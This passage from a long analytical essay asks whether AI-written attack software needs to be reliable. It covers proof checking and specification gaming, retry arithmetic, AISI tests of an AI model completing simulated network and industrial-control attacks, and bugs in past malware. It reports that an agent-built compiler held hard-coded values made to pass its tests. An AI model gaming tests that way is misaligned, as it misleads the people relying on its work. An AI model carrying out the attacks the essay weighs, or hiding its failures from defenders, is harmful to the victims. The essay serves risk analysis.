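Even without useful messages, the loop would produce reliable results if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. If a model writes a correct program with a valid proof in only 2% of its attempts, it needs 50 attempts on average and has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in 300. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so they only use up computing time.

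By comparison, a set of tests might wrongly pass 1% of faulty programs. In 10,000 attempts, the same model writes 200 correct programs and 9,800 faulty ones, and 98 of the faulty ones pass. About a third of the 298 programs that pass are therefore wrong.

The real figure could be worse, because a model that can see the tests may write code to fit them. Anthropic used a group of AI agents to build a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. De Moura reports that this one contains fixed values meant to satisfy the tests.

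The 99.8% figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because METR's agents mostly either completed a task in every run or failed it in every run. If a proof is beyond a model, 300 attempts may be no better than one. But the user is then left with no accepted program, which is much less dangerous for them than an accepted program that is wrong.

The case for proofs also assumes that the proof checker is sound. A loop that retries until a proof passes will tend to find any flaw in the checker that lets false proofs through. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement accepted, according to Lean's release notes (2026). According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, produced with AI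 assistance, revealed the bug, and they had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura recommends running independent checkers as well. That makes a false proof less likely to survive, though according to Lean's notes on another bug, one independent checker accepted the same false proof that Lean did.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a different way to cheat. Its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of an operation and the compiled code that carried it out. The proof relied on the compiler as well as the kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Anyone could see the reliance on the compiler by using Lean to list the proof's assumptions.

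### A valid proof of the wrong thing

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs. But a program can still game the specification. Suppose someone who wants a sorting program specifies only the first requirement, that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof of this is very short and valid, so a perfect checker will accept it.

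Adding requirements one at a time closes some gaps and leaves others open:

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it | Output for 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Returns an empty list | nothing |
| In order, same length as the input | Repeats the first number | 2, 2, 2 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Keeps one of each value and fills up with copies of the smallest | 1, 1, 2 |
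| In order, each number as often as in the input | None | 1, 2, 2 |

The last specification allows only one output for each input, but it does not limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found one in order would also meet the specification. For 20 numbers there are about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, so at a billion a second it could run for 77 years.

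A program's running time can make it insecure. De Moura describes an encryption program that gives correct answers but takes slightly different times depending on the secret key, so an eavesdropper can work out the key by timing it. Ordinary tests and human reviewers would miss this. A proof would catch it, provided the specification requires the running time not to depend on the key.

His most impressive example also shows how much rests on the choice of theorem. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original data, at every compression level:

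decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so the equation alone can't rule out a useless version. Claude's version is a real compressor, and it passed the original library's tests. Those tests, along with people's knowledge of what compression is for, ruled out the useless version.

De Moura's partial remedy is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and moves it to the output. The model then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result. This rules out the trick with the empty list, but someone has to be able to write the simple version, which is easier for sorting than for a banking system.

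Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move to the specification, but calls this progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. He thinks AI systems could help by translating between formal statements and English, with a manageable risk of losing some subtlety. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the Stanford researcher Brando Miranda would instead leave the answer to the verifier and the question to a human. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), Miranda adds that deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot delegate.

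A criminal who directs an AI system can notice when the specification asks for the wrong thing, though perhaps not reliably, but a system acting on its own has to write its specification with no one else to catch such mistakes.

### Errors that a language refuses

A proof needs a specification for each program, but a programming language's rules protect every program written in that language without the programmer having to specify anything.

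Most languages label values with types, such as number, text or date. In many of them, the compiler checks these labels before the program runs and rejects code that multiplies a date by a name. A programmer can also give Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures separate types, so that the compiler rejects code that compares them. This helps when one part of a program uses the right unit and another part does not. It would not have helped the gardener, who would have labelled her thermometer's readings as Celsius.

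Rust adds rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data in memory. Each piece has one owner at a time, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but only while the owner exists. Several parts may read the data at once, or one part may change it while no other part has access.

Suppose the greenhouse program keeps the day's temperatures in a list. At midnight one part deletes the list, and a minute later another part uses an old reference to the list to calculate the average. A typical C compiler will accept this, and the program may average whatever now occupies that memory. A Rust compiler rejects the program because the reference would outlast the list. The same rules prevent two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same moment, an error that is especially hard to reproduce in testing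 because it depends on timing.

Some errors still stop a Rust program while it runs, such as a request for the thirteenth item in a list of twelve. Stopping is a great improvement on C for someone protecting a server, but an attacker's program still fails if it stops before finishing its work.

Lean's types can contain a whole specification. The sorting program's type can require it to return a list that is in order and contains each item as many times as the input list does. A version that drops duplicates then fails the type check, much as multiplying a date by a name would. Ordinary types are small proofs about a program, and full verification extends the same idea but takes much more effort.

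Strict languages can also reduce that effort. According to a June 2026 talk published by Lean (2026), Microsoft has rewritten SymCrypt, its core encryption library, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates safe Rust into Lean. Engineers write their usual Rust, and the verification team proves theorems about the translation. Rust's ownership rules prevent anything else from changing a piece of data while a function is changing it, so the translator can treat the function as a mathematical one that turns an input into an output, without tracking the rest of memory.

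Parnas expected little from new languages, but one recent test suggests that the gain can be large, at least for memory errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent look for faults in the Lean version of zlib without telling it that the code had proofs. In more than 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. The two bugs it did find were in parts that no proof covered. The absence of memory errors is probably due in large part to the language, since the compression theorem is about recovering the data and does not mention memory.

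### Applying the argument to an attack

Some of an attacker's code, such as compression and encryption, does the same work as ordinary software. Both follow published standards, so an attacker can specify them as precisely as Microsoft can. The economic argument therefore applies to them almost unchanged, and cheaper proofs would weaken premise 2, that AI systems write this software with serious faults.

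Attackers may even have more reason than ordinary developers to spend money on correctness. Kleppmann suggests that bugs persist partly because users, not developers, bear the losses they cause. But if a bug makes an attack fail, the attacker bears the loss. Many attackers would lose nothing, though, from a bug that spreads the damage to bystanders, and would not spend money to prevent it.

If proofs became easy to produce, they would make the most difference to attackers with a lot to lose, who would otherwise hold back for the reasons Parnas gives. A proof can justify some trust in software without a rehearsal, so a government that would have waited might decide to attack.

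Without proofs, small error rates compound across the parts of a program, as they do across the steps of an attack. De Moura argues that proofs prevent this. If every part has a proof and the parts' specifications fit together, the whole program is correct by construction, whether it has 30 parts or 3,000. This is a good answer to compounding errors within a program. But many steps of an attack are actions on someone else's network, and the kernel cannot check how that network will respond.

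Any proof about an attack therefore rests on assumptions about the target. De Moura considers this an advantage because anyone writing a proof must state every assumption. He adds that wrong assumptions show up as steps nobody can prove. This is true of an assumption that conflicts with the program or with another assumption, but not of one like the gardener's belief about her thermometer.

Still, an attacker who can investigate the target can use a written list of assumptions to decide what to find out, and can write the program to confirm some of them before it acts. An agent inside the network could check more of them and revise the proof as it learned. That would leave only the assumptions the attacker can't check without giving the attack away, such as how quickly the staff would disconnect the machines.

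Kleppmann's rule also applies to attackers who could afford the proofs. They will pay for a proof only if they expect the bugs to cost them more, so an attacker whose faulty software already does enough damage has no reason to buy even a cheap one.

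## The case that destructive software need not be reliable

Some attackers may never need better software, or a proof that it works. People who take the third view reject premise 1 of the sceptical case, which is that software capable of catastrophic damage must be complex and must work in conditions its author cannot rehearse. They argue that breaking a computer system is easier than running one, and that an attacker whose program fails can often try again.

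### A looser specification

If a program that sorts lists is given three digits, it could return any of 1,000 three-digit lists, but only one is correct. A saboteur succeeds if the program returns any of the other 999, crashes, or runs forever.

Many faults that ruin ordinary software would hardly matter to an attacker, whose program may only need to work once or in part. A gardener has to manage her greenhouse windows correctly all year, but a vandal could kill her plants by leaving the windows open on one freezing night. Similarly, if a wiper, which is malware that erases data, crashes halfway through a disk, the owner still loses half the files.

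One broken computer is not a catastrophe, because its owner can restart it and restore lost files from backups. To cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the damage has to reach a great many machines and persist despite repairs. That requirement is looser than the requirements for banking software, but much stricter than making something stop working, and very few faults would meet it by chance.

### Harm that nobody intended

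In April 2016 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and then a Google executive, was asked about the risk of robots overthrowing people. According to Nextgov's *Vint Cerf*, he was less worried about "artificial intelligence and robots" than about "software and robots", since a bug in a device that operates by itself can do harm. He also thought AI was not sophisticated enough to take over. That is less reassuring ten years later, but his worry about bugs doesn't depend on how sophisticated AI is.

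Cerf said the headline he feared was "100,000 Refrigerators Attack Bank of America". Unlike with the massage chair, an attacker would control the refrigerators, having got in because the owners had neglected updates or installed malware along with an update.

A much larger accident happened in July 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded planes, and about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were disrupted, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

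The $5.4 billion figure comes from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), a report by the cyber insurer Parametrix. It excludes Microsoft and every company outside the Fortune 500, so the worldwide loss was higher. Still, it would take about 37 losses of $5.4 billion to reach $200 billion. Parametrix's chief executive told Claims Journal (2024) that the outage showed the "boundaries" of such an event as well as its possible extent. An attack might exceed those boundaries, because technicians could bring these computers back with their data intact, whereas an attacker might have erased the data.

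The outage supports the third view only in part. It is good evidence that the harmful part of an attack can be crude, but no evidence that the rest can be. CrowdStrike's customers had already installed its software and allowed it to update itself, so the faulty update did not have to break in or spread, and the system that delivered it worked as intended. An attacker has to take over a delivery system like this or build a substitute, and a bug at that stage could end the attack before it does any damage.

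It is also an extreme case, and a bug picked at random is very unlikely to cost billions of dollars. Microsoft noted that software updates occasionally cause disruptions, but that incidents this large are infrequent.

### The arithmetic of trying again

The sceptic's 30-step attack, with a 95% chance at each step, succeeded in 21% of attempts. Call this probability *q*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

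1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 21%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Even with *q* at 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance.

The formula assumes that failures cost nothing. In practice, a failure may lead the police to the attacker, prompt defenders to close the vulnerability everywhere, or persuade a developer to shut down the AI system responsible. Let *d* be the probability that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign in one of these ways, and let *P* be the probability that the campaign eventually succeeds if the attacker never gives up. The first attempt can end in three ways:

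- It succeeds, with probability *q*.
- It fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − *q*)*d*.
- It fails but the campaign goes on, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The attacker is then back at the start and again has a chance *P*.

Adding up the routes to success gives:

*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*P*

Moving the terms with *P* to one side gives *P* × [1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)] = *q*. The square bracket multiplies out to *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*, so:

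*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (*q*) | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 21% | 96% | 73% | 35% | 21% |
| 55% | 99% | 92% | 71% | 55% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds for the campaign are the odds for one attempt divided by *d*, the chance that a failure ends the campaign. Halving *d* therefore helps an attacker as much as doubling the odds that an attempt works, so unreliable software is much less of a handicap if its failures go unnoticed.

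The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured something close to *q*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported six out of ten for a newer version. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so *d* was effectively zero. The tests show that *q* is no longer negligible on small, weakly defended networks, but they are not enough to calculate *P* for a defended one.

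An attacker can also avoid the effect of *d* by making all the attempts at once, before defenders can react to the first failure. Ten simultaneous attempts would still give a 91% chance of at least one success if they were independent. But an agent that makes its attempts one after another can learn from each failure and repair its code before the next, provided the campaign survives. If repairs raise *q* from 21% on the first attempt to 40% on the second and 60% on the third, and *d* is 50%, the agent has a 44% chance of success within three attempts, compared with 33% without repairs.

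### Attempts that fail together

All of this arithmetic treats the attempts as independent. If an agent's 21% success rate is an average over targets it always defeats and targets it never defeats, ten attempts against any one target are no more likely to succeed than one.

Most cases lie in between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ is "an upper bound, not a prediction" when attempts at the same problem are correlated. It models the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a curve for probabilities that vary from case to case. In this model, if *q* averages 21% and attempts on the same target have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one success is 48% after ten attempts, 68% after a hundred and 80% after a thousand. The 0.5 correlation is only an illustration, but METR's agents mostly completed a task every time or never, which suggests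 that the correlation can be high.

AI systems show the same slow climb on mathematics and coding problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems a model solves at least once often follows a power law as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to problems so hard that they stay unsolved after very many attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the same warning about repeated security assessments, where using an average in place of varied difficulty makes the outlook too optimistic.

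Bay and Yearick also argue that making many attempts helps only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Nobody can for most questions that people ask an AI system, but an attacker who wants to shut down a company's computers can usually see whether they are down.

The attacker might still hope to avoid shared failures by having the program written several times, as engineers did for safety-critical software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

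In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, the kind of software Parnas had just refused to trust. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before being run on the same million random inputs as the others. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders.

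AI systems do much the same. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the old specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. These programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 115. Many calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by outvoting the worst programs.

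Programs are more likely to fail on the same inputs when one model writes them all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, which for destructive software would include machines the attacker did not foresee. Most of the twelve models were small or old by 2026 standards.

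It's unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in other tasks, such as answering benchmark questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

These experiments are less discouraging for an attacker than for an engineer. Majority voting works only if most of the versions are right, while an attacker may need only one that works. The versions have to differ, because copies of one program share every mistake. No input caused more than eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs to fail, so any nine of them would have included at least one that worked on that input. However, those programs had all passed 200 tests on a clearly specified problem. If attack programs fail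 four times out of five, the problem is harder, and more of the versions would probably share the fatal mistake.

### What a failure gives away

A failed attempt can also teach defenders the method. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) defines the Stealth of an attack method as the chance that it still works after someone uses it, and its Persistence as the chance that it still works after a period without use. Stealth roughly corresponds to 1 − *d*, although a successful attack can expose a method too.

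In the main example in "Timing of Cyber Conflict", a die roll decides each year how much is at stake, and the attacker either uses an attack method or saves it. A gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now. If the method has an 80% chance of still working next year when saved, but only a 10% chance when used, the attacker does best to wait for a three or higher. If the chance is 80% either way, the attacker does best to strike whatever the roll.

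Waiting to use a method is more worthwhile when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as they often do for governments. The stakes are much the same every day for criminals who sell stolen card details, and perhaps for terrorists who simply want to cause harm. Under the model, they do best to use a method as soon as possible. Parnas's argument, discussed earlier, implies that attackers with little to lose would be the most willing to accept unreliable software. They would also use up their methods early, and once defenders fix a vulnerability, other attackers who were saving it cannot use it either.

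Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks through previously unknown vulnerabilities. The figure is over a decade old, but it suggests that *d* can be low while an attacker is quietly breaking in and looking around. Nobody can erase the computers of a thousand companies without being noticed, so *d* must rise sharply once the damage starts. An attack can therefore tolerate many bugs in its early stages, as long as they don't raise an alarm, but far fewer in the last.

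### Attacks with only one chance

When *d* is 100%, *P* equals *q*, and the attacker has a one-shot task. Attacks on industrial plants, such as power stations and chemical works, come closest to this. The same instructions will erase thousands of similar office computers, but each plant is different. The software has to push particular machines past their limits despite safety devices designed to prevent this. An error may only trigger a safe shutdown and alert the staff.

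Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, had to be built very carefully. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it used four previously unknown vulnerabilities, damaged centrifuges by briefly speeding them up, and hid the changes from the control panel. Even so, it disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, and only temporarily.

AI systems have begun to complete simulated attacks of this kind. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI could restart its simulation after each of the seven failures, but a real plant's operators would have investigated them.

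An attacker rehearsing with the software would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it works more than 90% of the time, and about 300 to be as confident that it works more than 99% of the time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. An attacker can accept far lower reliability, so the number of rehearsals is manageable, but making them realistic is much harder. Twenty-nine successes on a replica prove little if its safety valve differs from the target's. A government may be able to build an accurate copy of a plant, but most criminals could not.

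### Which catastrophes need reliable software

Reliability matters least when the harm adds up across many targets. Suppose an attacker expects to do $300 billion of damage by erasing ten million computers, but the software fails at random on 30% of them. The damage falls to $210 billion, which is still catastrophic. If the attack depends on disabling ten control centres at the same moment, and the software has a 70% chance of working at each, the attack has only a 3% chance of succeeding.

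Software that spreads by itself falls between these cases. Suppose each copy tries to take over three new machines. If it succeeds half the time, each copy produces 1.5 more on average, and after 30 rounds the software has reached about 575,000 machines in all. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, each copy produces 0.9 more on average and the outbreak dies out. Such software can fail often and still spread widely, but if its success rate drops even slightly below one in three in this example, it does almost no damage. These figures again assume that failures are random, but a bug that appears on every machine of one type would prevent the software from taking over any of them.

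| Kind of attack | What has to work | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling many computers through a channel that already reaches them | Taking over the channel | Low once the attacker controls it |
| Many separate attacks whose losses add up | A fair share of the attempts | Low, unless one failure exposes the method |
| Erasing computers with software that spreads by itself | Spreading faster than defenders can stop it | Moderate |
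| Shutting down several essential services together | Every part, after a long time in hiding | High |
| Damaging physical plant | An accurate picture of the plant, usually at the first attempt | High |
| Taking over a country or the world | Nearly everything, against people who fight back | Highest |

Premise 1 is therefore false as a general rule, though it holds for the most demanding attacks. Meeting the catastrophic threshold by killing or badly injuring thousands of people will usually require one of the more demanding kinds of attack, because software mostly kills people through the machines and services they depend on. But a long enough failure of hospital computers might do it without any precision. Cruder software could meet the threshold by causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, if it reached enough important computers and did damage that took a long time to repair.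 CrowdStrike's update had much of the necessary reach, but only because its customers had given the company access to their machines.

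## What programming errors did in past cyberattacks

We can test premise 3, that bugs usually make an attack fail and seldom make it more harmful, against almost forty years of faulty malware. None of the best-known attacks killed thousands of people or did $200 billion of damage, so by that standard they all failed. To learn what effect the bugs had, we have to compare what each program did with what it would probably have done without them.

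### Ransomware that left the originals behind

WannaCry was a ransomware worm that broke out in May 2017. It encrypted victims' files, demanded money for the key, and spread from computer to computer by itself. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed on 14 March, according to US-CERT's *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware*, so it mostly hit computers whose owners had not installed the update. It hit 200,000 computers, according to Threatpost's *WannaCry Development Errors Enable File Recovery*.

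The WannaCry ransomware made an encrypted copy of each file but often failed to delete the original properly. *WannaCry mistakes that can help you restore files after infection*, by the security company Kaspersky, explains that the program left the unencrypted originals of read-only files in place, where victims could easily find them. Free recovery tools could restore many of the files it did delete. Kaspersky called the code quality "very low", and one of its analysts told Threatpost that the developers "were not experienced at developing at all".

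These errors hurt the extortion business, since a victim who can restore the files has no reason to pay, but they gave victims only limited help. Kaspersky published its findings about three weeks after the outbreak, and by then a firm that could not work without its files had already lost business. The protection from some of the errors also overlapped. According to The Register's *Crapness of WannaCrypt coding offers hope for ransomware victims* (2017), researchers had found a way to recover the keys from the memory of Windows XP computers that nobody had restarted. It then emerged that WannaCry did not reliably infect Windows XP.

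A different feature limited the damage much more. Each copy began by trying to contact a web address with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered, and continued only if it got no answer. After a security researcher registered the name, new copies that could reach the address stopped spreading.

Analysts disagree about what this check was for. Some think it was a kill switch, meant to let the worm's creators halt it. Others think it was a botched defence against analysis. Researchers often study malware in a sealed-off system that answers every request the program makes, so an answer from an address that does not exist would suggest that someone was studying the worm. The second explanation seems more likely to me only because anyone could trigger the switch by buying the domain name, and creators who wanted a private off switch had no reason to allow that.

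If the check was a kill switch, the worm stopped as its developers intended, and their mistake was in the specification. If it was a defence against analysis, they wrongly assumed that the domain name would stay unregistered. Threatpost treats the check as the first hint that the developers were not very good. Either way, the check cut the attack short, but only after the worm had reached a great many computers.

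A slightly different bug would have had the opposite effect. If ransomware loses the decryption key, nobody can restore the files, even if the victim pays, so the attack destroys files it was meant to hold for ransom. This later happened with the ransomware VECT and Sicarii.

### A botnet that its operators crashed

KmsdBot was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators used to flood websites with traffic. In late 2022, researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, were monitoring it when the attack commands stopped. Akamai's *Accidentally Crashing a Botnet* attributes this to a single command in which the operators left out the space between a website's name and the number after it. The program did not check its commands for mistakes, so it crashed when it tried to read an item that was not there.

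The operators had written KmsdBot in Go, which, like Rust, stops a program at such an error. Dark Reading's *Malware Authors Inadvertently Take Down Own Botnet* explains that the program also could not restart after a crash, so the operators had to infect the computers again. The cause is nearly certain because Akamai reproduced the crash with its own copy, but Akamai wrote only that the command "likely" crashed every copy in contact with the operators' server.

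The infections resumed after only 48 hours, according to slides from the following spring by Cashdollar (2023), one of the Akamai researchers. The operators later crashed the botnet again by sending it "ls", a common command for listing files, perhaps typed into the wrong window. Their new versions differed only in the address of the server that sent the commands.

This behaviour fits Kleppmann's rule about the cost of bugs well. A crash delayed the operators by a couple of days, and they apparently did not think preventing that was worth writing a few lines of code.

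### The blackout in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride opened the circuit breakers at a transmission station north of Kyiv and cut power to about a fifth of the city. *A Tale of Two Industroyers* describes it as the only malware known to have caused a blackout. Power was back after just over an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. That seems a small effect for an intrusion that had begun at least two months earlier.

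Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, came to believe that the blackout was only the first stage of the attack (Greenberg, 2019, *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*). In his theory, the attackers first opened the breakers, then disabled the station's computers so that the staff could not see the state of the equipment. Finally, they tried to disable four protective relays, which cut the power when the current becomes dangerous. If the staff had switched the power back on by hand without working relays, an overload might have wrecked a transformer or a power line, and the outage could have lasted for weeks or months.

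The last stage never reached the relays. Slowik (2018) found in *Anatomy of an attack* that the program reversed the order of the four numbers in the network addresses it sent traffic to. The attackers had built the list of addresses into the program, so they could not work around the error during the attack by giving it a reversed list. Slowik judged this part of the malware "effectively useless", and Dragos later wrote in a summary that the attack "as implemented failed".

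Analysts agree that the traffic did not reach its intended target. Greenberg reports that Dragos could not fully explain why, and that a network configuration mistake was likely. Slowik's earlier account is more specific, and anyone with a copy of the program can check it.

It is much less certain that the error saved the transformers. The station may have had backup relays, and the staff may have restored the power before the attack on the relays began. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik himself thought it unclear whether the plan would have worked without the error. Apart from the error, the attackers reached fewer of the utility's control systems than they had intended.

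Other bugs in the same malware made no difference. Salazar and colleagues ran the malware in a simulated power grid they built, then tested part of it on real equipment. One part misread the position of switches and treated several operating modes as one. Another part ignored every reply from the equipment, including error messages, and kept running. On Siemens devices, the part they tested either failed to interpret the data or sent commands that had no physical effect. On an ABB device running in a testing mode, it moved the breakers.

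Salazar and colleagues conclude that the attackers were targeting ABB equipment and had apparently tested their program only on equipment they knew the victim used. The program failed on another manufacturer's products, which makes it bad software by ordinary standards, but it worked in the one place the attackers needed it to.

A second version appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It followed the communication standard far more closely, which also made it harder to detect by looking for irregular traffic. Its targets were written into the program, which Salazar and colleagues tentatively attribute to haste. The grid's operators discovered it, and it caused no known blackout. The improved code did not make the attack more successful, because the defenders had also improved or were luckier.

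In an earlier attack, in December 2015, intruders took over the operators' screens remotely and opened the breakers by hand, and some customers lost power for up to six hours. That outage was longer than the one the automatic program caused a year later. The comparison is weak evidence because the two attacks had different targets, but it fits the distinction between a finished program and an agent that can see what it is doing. Even in 2016, according to Slowik, the intruders did most of the work with stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools. They could correct mistakes in that work as they went, but they could not correct the reversed addresses in the program.

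### A refinery that shut itself down

In 2017 intruders broke into the safety system of Petro Rabigh, an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The intruders' malware, Triton, could change how the safety system behaved. E&E News reports that investigators took the access to the safety system as a sign that the intruders had also breached the ordinary controls. It compares the worst that might have happened with the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Even an accident several times as deadly would therefore have fallen far short of the catastrophic threshold.

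In June 2017 the intruders caused a safety system to shut down the plant, but the staff blamed a mechanical fault. In August it happened again, and the owners called in investigators, who found the malware. According to an article circulated by the mailing list InfoSec News, "a flaw in the code gave the hackers away".

Other accounts are less definite about the flaw. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that the intruders may have set off the shutdown by accident while exploring how the system worked. Purdue cyberTAP, a university training programme, attributes the shutdown to another safety system, which detected the change in the code. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, records only that the intruders tripped a controller into a "failed safe state". Nobody seems to think the intruders wanted to stop the plant. The shutdown could have resulted from a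 bug in their program, a clumsy experiment, a safeguard that worked properly, or more than one of these.

The intruders' aim is also uncertain. Dark Reading's headline, *TRITON Attacker Disrupts ICS Operations, While Botching Attempt to Cause Physical Damage*, implies that they tried to cause damage and failed, but E&E News writes that the outcome "turned on the hackers' restraint". If they were holding back, the error did not prevent an explosion, though it did end their access before they could change their minds.

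The intruders had planned for their own mistakes. According to MITRE, the malware tried to return the controller to normal if something went wrong, and overwrote itself with meaningless data if the controller did not recover in time. This did not keep the plant running, but the staff misread the first shutdown, which gave the intruders about two more months. Even in an attack on a physical plant, then, attackers sometimes get more than one attempt.

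### Copies that would not stop

The Morris worm is the clearest case of an error that made an attack worse. Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes how the worm collected information about users and networks and broke into more machines through flaws in their software. It did not erase files.

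Morris had foreseen that a worm might infect the same computer repeatedly until the computer could do nothing else. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, drawing on court documents, explains that he had the worm check each machine for an existing copy and move on if the machine reported one. But Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

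The worm installed another copy of itself after one in seven yes answers from computers that already had one, which was far too often. A computer that answered yes 70 times would acquire ten extra copies. Each of those copies then searched for more machines, so every computer on the network had to answer more often and acquired still more copies. If Morris had chosen every thousandth yes instead, the first 70 would have added none.

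*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the Morris worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted the internet for days. The code did exactly what Morris had told it to do, but he was wrong about how the network would respond. The worm carried nothing destructive, so almost all of the harm came from this misjudgement. A spy would have regarded the same error as a failure, because it exposed the worm. One quiet copy on each machine might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

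### The costliest attack

NotPetya resembles the Morris worm at first glance, because it spread far beyond its apparent target. It began spreading on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, from the servers of a Ukrainian software company. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018), and the American and British governments blamed Russia.

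The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected hackers launch NotPetya malware attack* gives $1.2 billion. That must be too low, because reported losses at six large companies alone total almost $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. A loss of $10 billion is ten times the damage in California's definition of a catastrophe and one twentieth of the damage in OpenAI's.

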